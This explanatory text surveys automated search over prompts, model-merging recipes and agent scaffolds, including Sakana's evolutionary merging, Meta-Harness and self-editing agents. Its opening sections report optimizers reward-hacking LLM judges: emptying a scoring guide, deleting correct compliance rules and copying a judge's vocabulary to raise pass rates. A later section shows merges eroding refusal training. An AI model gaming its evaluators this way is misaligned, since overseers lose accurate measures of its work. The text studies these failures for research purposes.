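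A developer who already has a list of loopholes may be able to predict which one training will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a lone bracket, to mathematics problems. The prediction multiplies how often the model gives such an answer before training by how often the judge accepts it. For example, in a training step with 256 responses, an answer that appears 2% of the time and passes 60% of the time would earn about three undeserved rewards (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). Another that appears 0.5% of the time and passes 90% of the time would earn about one, so the model should learn the first answer sooner.

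In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a loophole, the first one it exploited had the highest predicted number of rewards. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that loophole in only six of those runs. But Lyu and colleagues had to add the bad answers to the model's fine-tuning data because it almost never produced them on its own. Prompt search could complement this method by suggesting loopholes that nobody had thought to list.

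### Someone has to read it

An automated loop can deploy a bad prompt before anyone looks at it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype that tuned a judge of code quality to match reference ratings from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the empty prompt, although a person would have noticed the missing guide immediately.

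Other failures in Wahi's systems would be harder to spot. One optimizer deleted correct compliance rules to match a wrong label in its data. The finished prompt could look reasonable, and only a comparison with the previous version would show the deletion. Another optimizer adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at identifying defects. A reader can easily mistake instructions to use certain terms for harmless style advice.

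Long prompts are also unpleasant to read. In a user study for *Promptimizer* (2025), a tool that helps people tune their own content filters, one participant complained that an automatically optimized prompt was a "huge block of text" and hard to follow.

Even when a prompt contains a clear instruction, the model may not follow it. In Hinted MMLU, the judge flagged 30 of the 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less. Most of these prompts told the executor to repeat an earlier answer, but the user's message told it not to, and the executor often obeyed the user. In Han and Kim's tests, the tuned prompts usually still stated the required format, but the model often didn't follow it.

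An optimized prompt can be easier to inspect for reward hacking than a change to weights, particularly when a language model wrote the prompt and the hack is simple. To benefit from this, a developer has to read each new prompt alongside the task and the previous version, then test it on a measure other than the score used in the search.

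## Evolutionary search for model merging recipes

A merge recipe can be much shorter than an optimized prompt and still be harder to interpret. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three models into one that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The recipe was six numbers, which an outer loop found by building and testing 1,000 merged models. Those numbers determined about seven billion weights, and nobody could predict the merged model's behaviour by reading them.

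### Why models with a shared base can be combined

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network. The hidden units in a layer have no fixed order, since swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Unit 12 in one network may therefore compute the same feature as unit 700 in the other, and averaging mixes unrelated features. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because they start with the same units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

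As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain, such models tend to lie in the same region of low loss. Moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other then doesn't cross a region where the model performs badly. They give a bound for a simple average of two models, θ₁ and θ₂:

loss(average) ≤ mean of the two losses + (C/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Here C is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts the largest possible penalty to a quarter. On a mathematics test, the guarantee is only that the merged model won't do much worse than the average of a strong model and a weak one. It doesn't explain why some merged models beat all their sources, and researchers still don't know why the low-loss region is wide enough for very different tasks.

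A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base. Merging adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the base:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ is a task vector, and each λ is a coefficient that sets how much of it to add. Suppose a model had only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics model | 14 | 9 | 13 |
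| Japanese model | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| Mathematics task vector | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Japanese task vector | 1 | 6 | −2 |

With both coefficients at 0.5, the first merged weight is 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 12.5, and the other two are 12.5 and 10.5. Coefficients that add up to 1 give a weighted average of the models. The sum can also be more than 1, which amplifies the changes from fine-tuning.

In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) explains this arithmetic by treating task vectors as approximate gradients. After a single step of gradient descent, a task vector is exactly the negative gradient times the step size. Because gradients are additive, adding two such task vectors to the base model gives the same weights as one training step on both tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is only approximate.

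### TIES and DARE

The third weight in the example shows how task vectors can interfere. Mathematics training raised it by 3 and Japanese training lowered it by 2, so the average changes it by only 0.5. TIES, a merging method from 2023, reduces such conflicts in three steps:

1. **Trim.** Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Keeping the two largest leaves (4, 0, 3) and (0, 6, −2).
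2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For the third weight, 3 − 2 = 1, so the sign is positive.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign. This gives (4, 6, 3).

Adding the result to the base with a coefficient of 1 gives weights of 14, 16 and 13, which preserve the largest changes from both models.

DARE instead deletes changes at random. It sets a fraction p of the entries in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, the mathematics vector might become (8, 0, 6). Each change keeps the same size on average, but the two models now alter fewer of the same weights. This works when many of the changes from fine-tuning are redundant. Developers often combine the two methods as DARE-TIES.

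### Sakana's search

In 2024, merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, but people mostly chose merging recipes by intuition. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice with two kinds of search, used separately and together.

A search in **parameter space** mixes the models' weights. Akiba and colleagues used DARE-TIES with two numbers for each source model: its mixing weight and its density, the share of changes to keep. They tried setting these numbers separately for each layer and sharing them across several layers. More complicated recipes brought no notable improvement, which they attribute to having too few questions to search with. Their reported mathematics model therefore uses one mixing weight and one density per source across all layers, or six numbers for three sources.

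To choose the numbers, they used CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It describes promising recipes with a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points with a centre, a width and a shape. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw several recipes at random from the cloud. For six numbers, the standard setting is nine recipes.
2. Build each merged model and score it.
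3. Move the centre of the cloud toward the recipes that scored best.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions where good recipes were found, and widen or narrow it depending on whether the centre is still moving steadily.

If recipes do well only when the mathematics weight and the Japanese density are both high, the cloud becomes a diagonal ellipse, so later draws tend to raise both together. The covariance matrix describes this shape. Unlike GEPA, CMA-ES doesn't use a language model to work out why a candidate failed.

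The search started with every number at 0.5. It scored 1,000 recipes on 1,069 questions each, which required just over a million answers.

A search in **data-flow space** leaves the layers' weights unchanged and looks for a new path through the layers. The text might pass through most of one model and then alternate between layers from both. Two 32-layer models have 64 layers in total. If each of 60 steps can use any one of these layers or none, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹.

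Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by listing the 64 layers in order, repeating the list three times, and letting the search include or skip each of the 192 entries. That still leaves 2¹⁹² paths, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. CMA-ES can handle these choices because each one depends on whether a continuous number is above zero.

On a new path, a layer may receive input from a layer it never followed during training. The search therefore also tunes factors that scale the input at each new connection. Removing these factors from a finished model reduced its performance by more than 20%. The longer path also increases the model's size from 7 billion to about 10 billion parameters.

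The **combined** method first merges models in parameter space, then uses the result as a source for a data-flow search.

### Japanese mathematics and images

All three source models were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma specialized in Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel specialized in mathematics in English. The test had 250 grade-school math problems in Japanese, and an answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The search used a separate set of 1,069 problems.

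| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES with default settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Parameter-space search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Data-flow search | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Combined search | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The parameter-space search beat the best source model by 22 points and the default recipe by 17. TIES with default settings scored 4.4%, so the choice of recipe mattered a great deal. For comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 50.4% and GPT-4 78.8%. These models are all long obsolete.

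Much of the merged model's gain probably came from making an existing math skill usable in Japanese. Song and Zheng describe the skill as one that neither kind of parent had. This is true on the Japanese test, but WizardMath already scored 83.2% on GSM8K, the English dataset the problems came from. Akiba and colleagues also compared answers from a merged model and the math model it was built from, and found cases where the math model reasoned correctly but got no credit because it did so in English.

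The combined search scored 3.2 points higher than the parameter-space search, a difference of eight questions, or about one standard error. Akiba and colleagues also tried every pairing and order of models in the data-flow searches and reported the best score, which favours those methods. The results therefore don't clearly show that rearranging layers adds anything to a good mix of weights.

Each source model was also fine-tuned on the 1,069 search questions. The best of these models scored 43.2% on Japanese mathematics, but its general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9. With so few questions, searching for the six numbers that define the merge worked better than fine-tuning all of a model's weights.

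The parameter-space search still worked fairly well with some poorly chosen source models. A slightly modified version of the search scored 50.0%. Adding up to four irrelevant models, such as ones for German or biomedicine, lowered that score by at most 3.2 points, and adding eight lowered it to 40.8%.

The method also worked on two 13-billion-parameter models, which scored 13.2% and 8.0% on Japanese mathematics before merging. The parameter-space merge scored 31.2%, and the combined version scored 34.0%. One data-flow search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model. Removing that layer alone from the original mathematics model raised its score from 8% to 10%, although this is a difference of only five questions.

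Akiba and colleagues also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and left LLaVA's image-processing part unchanged. Shisa Gamma can't take images, so LLaVA is the only source model to compare the merged model with. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and gave zero to answers that were not in Japanese.

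| Model | General image questions | Questions about Japanese scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 14.3 | 41.1 |
| TIES with default settings | 16.0 | 46.5 |
| Parameter-space search | 19.7 | 51.2 |
| Data-flow search | 16.8 | 46.5 |
| Combined search | 20.4 | 47.6 |

TIES with default settings achieved about a third of the gain from parameter-space search on general questions and about half of it on questions about Japanese scenes. The Japanese-scene test had only 50 questions, so small differences there mean little.

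### Cheaper searches and larger models

MERGE³, a method in Crisostomi's thesis, reduces the computation needed to score candidate merges by up to a factor of 50 using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The theory assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each model. Once the difficulties are known, a new model's answers to a small set of questions can predict its score on the whole test.

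A 50-fold reduction would cut Sakana's 1,069 questions per candidate to about 21. A plain average over 21 random questions would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is too large to separate similar recipes. The method therefore depends on predicting the remaining answers well. Song and Zheng report that MERGE³ makes evolutionary merging feasible on consumer graphics cards.

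Bayesian optimization saves evaluations by using a surrogate model, as MIPROv2 does. According to Song and Zheng, it finds competitive mixing coefficients with far fewer trials than evolutionary search but has trouble with the many yes-or-no choices in data-flow space. They suggest using it to refine the coefficients once the layer order is fixed.

These methods have also become easier to use. MergeKit, the most popular merging toolkit, now includes evolutionary merging, and the Mergenetic library lets users combine different merging methods with different evolutionary algorithms. CycleQD searches for a collection of merged models with different agent skills instead of a single best model. Work on evolutionary merging has continued with *EvoGM* (2026) and *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026).

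The evidence on larger language models favours simple formulas. Song and Zheng describe an evaluation by Hitit and colleagues of six merging methods on four open models. Only task arithmetic, a weighted sum of task vectors, reliably improved performance. Newer methods, which had done well on smaller models, often made these larger ones much worse.

One reason may be that methods such as TIES address the wrong problem. In a study by Cao and colleagues, also covered in the survey, some combinations of models failed badly under every merging method. These failures had almost no correlation with how often the task vectors disagreed in sign, but they correlated strongly with differences in the models' internal activity, which the weights alone don't show. A search can reject merges that do badly on its test questions, but it can't help if no recipe works for the chosen models.

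The survey also cites Tam and colleagues, who found that many methods' gains shrank or disappeared when a task required several skills at once. Sakana's test required both Japanese and mathematics, which makes it better evidence than separate tests of each skill, but the search had optimized for that same combination.

Public evidence that frontier models use merging is limited. The main industrial example in Song and Zheng's survey is Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which used merging to transfer skills from a model that reasons at length to one that reasons more briefly. The survey also describes work by Khalifa and colleagues, who optimized the coefficients for merging checkpoints at a scale of 100 billion parameters and got good results even from checkpoints that developers would normally discard. This suggests that searching over coefficients can work on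 large models, but neither example shows that today's leading closed models use such a search.

### Does safety training survive?

Sakana's search for the mathematics recipe rewarded only correct answers in Japanese, so it could have selected a recipe that weakened the effects of safety training without the score showing it. Akiba and colleagues note that their study did not cover alignment and that some merged models gave incoherent answers.

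*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. A single misaligned source model can be enough to make the merged model misaligned. This matters because people often merge models from public repositories and may know little about how each one was trained.

Merging can also damage a safety skill when both sources were trained for safety. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model. One learned to grade how harmful medical prompts were on a four-point scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreak attempts. They merged the two with equal weights, using four standard methods. The table includes two of these:

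| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Simple average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four methods preserved refusal, but no merged model graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Random guessing among four grades would give 25%, so the merged models probably often gave no grade.

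The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. However, the refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its task vector was four to five times larger in every layer. A merge with equal coefficients therefore contained much more of the refusing model's change than of the other model's.

When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on as many examples as the grading model, DARE-TIES gave nearly the opposite result. The merged model graded 20.0% of prompts correctly and refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, although the retrained source had refused 77.0%. With a simple average, grading remained poor at 10.5% and refusal fell to 58.8%, so the size of the task vectors can't fully explain the results. The experiment tested only equal coefficients on one small model, and a search might have found a better balance.

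Choudhary and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading model had needed, but those heads no longer supported the grading once the weights were mixed. General statistics about the weights did not reveal this damage. Checking the components does not certify the merged model, so a developer has to test the merged model itself, whether or not the law treats it as a new model.

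Developers sometimes merge a chat model with its own base, for example to bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the share of base weights rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the level of the base models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

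The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a merged model's behaviour can fall outside the range of its source models' behaviour. Sakana's mathematics model, for example, outscored all three of its source models. The knowledge test also doesn't measure whether a model would refuse to give out the information.

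Merging can also help restore safety. Fine-tuning for a new task often weakens a model's refusals, even when the training data are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones reduces this loss of safety while improving performance on the new task, without additional safety data. LED-Merging, another method in Song and Zheng's survey, identifies the neurons most important for safety and for the new task, then keeps conflicting changes separate.

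Hammoud and colleagues propose including safety in the optimization. They generate examples of safe responses and of the desired skill, then use both sets to tune the merging coefficients. The resulting models did well on safety and on the skill. An evolutionary search can do something similar by scoring safety and capability separately and keeping the Pareto frontier, so that the developer can choose a recipe after seeing the trade-offs. The final safety test then needs questions that the search did not use.

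## Meta-Harness and the search over scaffold code

GEPA can rewrite every prompt in a program that searches Wikipedia twice, but the program will still search twice and pass on the results in the same way, because the scaffold's code determines both. Since 2024, several outer loops have also searched over scaffold code, so a new candidate can add a step, a tool or a different way of choosing what the model sees.

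An early example, *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), writes workflows as code that calls a model at several points, and improves them with a tree search in which each node is a complete workflow. In each of up to 20 rounds, the search picks one of the best workflows so far or the blank starting template, spreading a fifth of the probability evenly among them and dividing the rest according to their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes one change, such as rewriting a prompt or adding a ready-made block that combines several answers, and the search runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions. It also records which changes helped or hurt each workflow, so that later edits to it don't repeat a mistake. On six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, the resulting workflows averaged 80.3 on test questions, compared with 76.0 for the best method designed by hand. AFlow could not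 change the model or its output format, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on mathematics, coding and reading questions rather than on agents that act over many steps.

### How Meta-Harness works

Meta-Harness, released in March 2026, has fewer built-in rules. Each candidate is a single Python file, usually 100 to 1,000 lines long, that controls the prompts, the retrieval of documents, the memory and the order of steps. The optimizer model is a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The search goes as follows:

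1. Score a few existing scaffolds on the search set. For each one, save a folder with its code, its scores and its execution traces, including tool calls.
2. Have the coding agent look through the folders with ordinary commands, such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given word. The agent decides which files to open.
3. Have the agent write two or three new scaffolds.
4. Check that each new program loads and runs on a few examples, and discard any that fail.
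5. Score the others on the search set, using a separate program, and save a folder for each.
6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over. Then take the Pareto frontier, for instance of accuracy and prompt length, and measure those scaffolds on the test set.

GEPA uses a formula to choose which candidate to edit next. Meta-Harness leaves this choice to the agent, which may revise the best scaffold, merge two or start again. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. People still have to tell the agent where the files are and what it must not change. In the researchers' experience, improving these instructions affected the search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates.

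### How much feedback the optimizer model gets

A scaffold's decision about what to store in memory can cause a failure many steps later, and a short summary of the failure may leave out the cause. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the records. They estimated how much material one evaluation produces for the optimizer model in the largest experiment of each method's paper:

| Method | What the optimizer model can see | Tokens per evaluation |
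|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Past instructions and their scores | 2,000 |
| GEPA | Reflections on recent attempts | 8,000 |
| TextGrad | Criticism of the current text | 15,000 |
| AlphaEvolve (a search for better algorithms) | Earlier programs and their scores | 22,000 |
| TTT-Discover (a search for solutions to hard problems) | Part of an earlier solution | 26,000 |
| Meta-Harness | All earlier code, scores and traces | 10,000,000 |

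The last figure is almost 400 times the next largest. The agent reads only part of this material because ten million tokens would not fit in its context. In a search on TerminalBench-2, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round. About 40% of them were code from earlier scaffolds, and another 40% were traces.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces matter by running the text-classification search described below with less information. In every version, the agent could read earlier code. With only the code and scores, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy and the best reached 41.3%. When model-written summaries were added, the median was 34.9% and the best 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. These scores come from the search set, so those of the best candidates are probably too high, but selection bias can't explain a 15-point gap between medians.

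Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found something similar with their own scaffold optimizer in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*. They first converted the traces into more readable text, but this sometimes removed details the optimizer model needed, and raw traces worked better.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It had five frontier models improve scaffolds on four benchmarks. Optimizers tended to gain less when they spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output, with correlations from −0.42 to −0.75. But they requested full traces in only 7 of the 180 runs, so the correlations are weak evidence about the value of full traces. The optimizers could already see how each development task had gone, and some may have read more because they were struggling.

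### Three experiments

**Text classification.** GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had to name the criminal charges in a case, the disease behind a set of symptoms, or the starting materials of a chemical reaction. The scaffold receives labelled examples and selects which ones to show with each new question. The search tried 40 candidates over 20 rounds. The chosen scaffold scored 48.6% on the test set, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed method, which builds up notes from experience. The chosen scaffold added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, while ACE added 50,800.

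Most of the gain came from the legal task, where accuracy rose from ACE's 29% to 45%. On the chemistry task, the new scaffold scored 14%, slightly below ACE's 16%. ACE was also a fairly weak baseline, because a scaffold that put all the labelled examples in the prompt scored 40.8%.

The winning program begins its prompt with a list of every possible label and the most relevant example of each. It then places similar examples with different labels side by side to show the model the boundaries between categories. Another program on the Pareto frontier calls the model twice, first for a draft answer and then to keep or revise the draft after seeing five retrieved examples with the same label and five with other labels. It scored 40.1%, nearly as much as ACE, with about an eighth of the winning program's context. On nine datasets that the search had not used, the winning program averaged 73.1%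 and ACE 70.2%.

For olympiad mathematics, the scaffold could retrieve examples from about 535,000 solved problems. The search used 250 problems and produced 109 candidate scaffolds. The chosen scaffold uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and applies a different retrieval rule to each category. For geometry, it returns one hard reference problem and the two closest matches by wording. For combinatorics, it removes near-duplicates and favours difficult problems.

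On 200 new problems, the scaffold found by the search raised the average score of five models from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held-out, but the search had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. This mistake doesn't weaken the result, because the other four gained about 5 points on average. Most of the gain came from retrieval rather than from the search over scaffolds. An ordinary keyword search reached 37.5%, and a standard method that retrieves five problems by similarity of meaning reached 38.1%. The similarity method slightly lowered two models' scores, while the new scaffold raised all five.

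**Command-line tasks.** On TerminalBench-2, the new scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, the handmade scaffold it builds on, to 76.4%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a pass rate of 37.6% with the new scaffold, 33.7% with Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% with the best other scaffold. The search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for details of particular tasks, but that check can't rule out subtler overfitting. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar search method on held-out tasks from this benchmark, the average gain was zero.

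According to its log, the agent's first two scaffolds each fixed a suspected bug and added an instruction for the executor to clean up after itself. Both scored 6 to 7 points below the starting scaffold's 64.4%. The agent concluded that the cleanup instruction had lowered the scores by making the executor delete files it still needed. It then tried the fixes without that instruction and scored 63.3%. After three more failures, it stopped changing how the scaffold worked and only added information. The resulting scaffold, which became the best candidate, runs one command before the first model call to list the contents of the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory.

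The agent's reasoning is plausible, but its evidence was noisy. With about 90 attempts per candidate, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the early drops could be partly due to chance. The final scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, most of which need unusual software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries. On these tasks, the list saves the executor the two to four turns it would otherwise spend checking what is installed.

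A strong starting scaffold also leaves less to improve. On the same benchmark, Ursekar and colleagues' optimizers closed an average of 13% of the gap to a perfect score when they started with a simple scaffold that scored 24.1%, but only 2% when they started with OpenCode, a ready-made coding agent that scored 38.0%.

### More frequent success or new abilities

Suppose a system solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. With 64 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. A scaffold that raises the success rate to 50% greatly helps someone who can try only once, but the system could already solve the problem without it.

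*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of gain "elicitation" and uses "expansion" for solving tasks that the system had failed in all of many earlier attempts. The difference matters for self-editing agents, which often learn from their own successes and so need a first one.

Meta-Harness ran with Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer model, and each system then got 64 or 128 attempts at every test task. The tuned scaffold was compared with the original scaffold, and with the original scaffold around a stronger model. If tuning expanded the range of tasks the system could solve, the tuned scaffold should keep its advantage over the original at high values of k in pass@k.

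Kim and colleagues first had to change how they scored some answers. HotpotQA normally requires an exact match, so "The Siberian Husky is larger than the Cirneco dell'Etna" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Siberian Husky". Under this rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and a scaffold that only shortened answers would have looked like a large improvement in ability. They instead accepted any response that contained the expected answer and that a judge model considered correct.

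The results for text classification compare GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Task and measure (%) | 20B, original scaffold | 20B, tuned scaffold | 120B, original scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases, pass@1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Diseases, pass@64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Criminal charges (LawBench), pass@1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Criminal charges (LawBench), pass@64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
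| Chemistry, pass@1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry, pass@64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the tuned 20B model beat the 120B model by 16 points with one attempt but trailed it by 4 points with 64; the 120B model took the lead at 11 attempts. The original 20B system solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once, and the tuned one solved 49 of these and seven others. The 49 cases that both systems solved account for 21 of the 25 points gained with one attempt, so most of the gain came from eliciting abilities the original system already had.

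A high pass@64 can also come from guessing. The disease task has 22 possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the correct answer 95% of the time, about as often as any of the three systems does. LawBench is a better test because it has 215 possible charges and a case can involve several.

Even there, a system that varies its answers more has an advantage when it gets many attempts. The tuned scaffold normally rebuilds its memory for each attempt. When Kim and colleagues had it reuse the same memory across attempts, pass@1 on LawBench hardly changed, but pass@64 fell from 56% to 53%. Part of the 120B model's lead at 64 attempts could therefore come from more varied answers rather than greater ability.

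Moving the tuned scaffold to three new classification tasks lowered pass@64 by 6 to 11 points. The code shows a likely reason for one of these losses. When a task has at least 30 short labels, the scaffold uses a prompt that allows several labels in one answer, which suits LawBench. The scaffold applied the same rule to Banking77, a dataset of customer messages to a bank, each with exactly one correct label. For a message from a customer who lived in the United States and needed a new card, the executor gave two labels and got no credit. Reading the program revealed this mistake, just as reading a prompt can reveal a reward hack.

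### Changing what the model can observe

On HotpotQA, the scaffold controls what the executor searches for as well as how it uses the results. One question depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The original scaffold's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on Litto. The executor reported that the text didn't mention the producer. The tuned scaffold searched for the name the first search had found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122.

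For a question like this, the chance of success is roughly

P(find the article) × P(answer correctly, given the article).

Both factors were about 98% with the tuned scaffold, but with the original one the first factor was zero or close to it. No success in 128 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. If the first factor is zero, neither extra attempts nor better reasoning about the articles already found can help.

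In the classification tasks, by contrast, the tuned scaffold mainly rearranges information that was already available. The original scaffold draws its examples at random from the same pool, so over 64 attempts it probably shows the model many of the useful ones. Better selection makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but repeated attempts with the original scaffold would eventually supply most of the same information. This would explain why the tuned scaffolds kept up better with the stronger models on HotpotQA and on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. On HotpotQA, both tuned scaffolds put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-32B at pass@1, and one remained ahead at pass@128.

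A change matters if it affects the evidence that reaches the model, and this doesn't always require new code. GEPA fixed the same weakness in a similar HotpotQA program by rewriting the prompt for the second search. Simply allowing more evidence didn't help. When Kim and colleagues raised the limits from two searches to 12 and from seven passages per search to 20, average pass@128 was 87.2%, about the same as the 87.8% under the tighter limits.

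On hard tasks, the tuned scaffolds never beat the stronger models, whatever the number of attempts:

| Hard tasks, pass@128 (%) | Original scaffold | Two tuned scaffolds | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Qwen3-8B; stronger: Qwen3-32B) | 70.7 | 70.7–73.2 | 78.0 |
| AppWorld (GPT-OSS-120B; stronger: same model with more reasoning) | 82.5 | 88.9–92.1 | 92.1 |

The HotpotQA percentages imply only 41 hard questions, so the tuned scaffolds solved at most one more than the original, and Qwen3-32B solved two or three more than the tuned scaffolds. All 40 candidates from one search scored below Qwen3-32B on these questions. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3% but left pass@128 unchanged. On AppWorld, the tuned scaffolds did solve four to six hard tasks that would otherwise have gone unsolved in 128 attempts, but this gain was at most as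 large as the gain from more reasoning.

These experiments don't isolate observation as the cause, because the two groups of tasks also differ in their models, length and scoring. Research on training gives this explanation mixed support. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extends what tool-using agents can solve on tasks that require gathering information in several steps. But the improvement came mostly from using the information better, and less from searching better.

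Stronger support comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. With a fixed scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3. Letting it revise its memory while it played raised the score to 59.3, and letting it also write its own tools and other parts of the scaffold raised it to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 25.9 and then 38.2. The tools compared successive frames, linked game states and marked routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed scaffold and 100 with the full set of changes. Because each scaffold was specific to one game, the results show how much an agent can gain by adapting to a single environment, but not that its tools would help elsewhere.

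Better access to information helps only if the executor can use it. Yang and colleagues tuned scaffolds for small models on routine business tasks, including finding anomalies in sensor data. On that task, the search for Gemma 4 26B wrote a new database tool that avoided the standard one's overlong output, reduced the number of tools from more than 40 to seven, and explained how the tables were named. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. The weaker Ministral 3 8B scored zero on the same task before and after the search.

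## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that edit their own scaffold

In Meta-Harness, a coding agent rewrites another program's scaffold while its own stays the same, so improving that program doesn't improve the search. A self-editing agent both solves the tasks and edits its own code, and the edited version makes the next edit. The model's weights stay fixed, which may limit what such editing can achieve.

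Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for a language-model agent, because a new tool may help one model and make another perform worse. Practical systems instead test each change on tasks.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to improve a piece of code. It then runs the improver on its own code:

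Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The score û measures how much an improver raises the quality of solutions to other tasks. Each improver writes the next one.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, uses a "meta agent" to write complete new agents in code. An outer loop scores each agent and adds it to an archive, which the meta agent consults before writing the next one. This process improves the agents without changing the meta agent itself.

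### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, combined an archive with self-editing. Their system (DGM for short) starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and its log from a failed task, and propose one general improvement.
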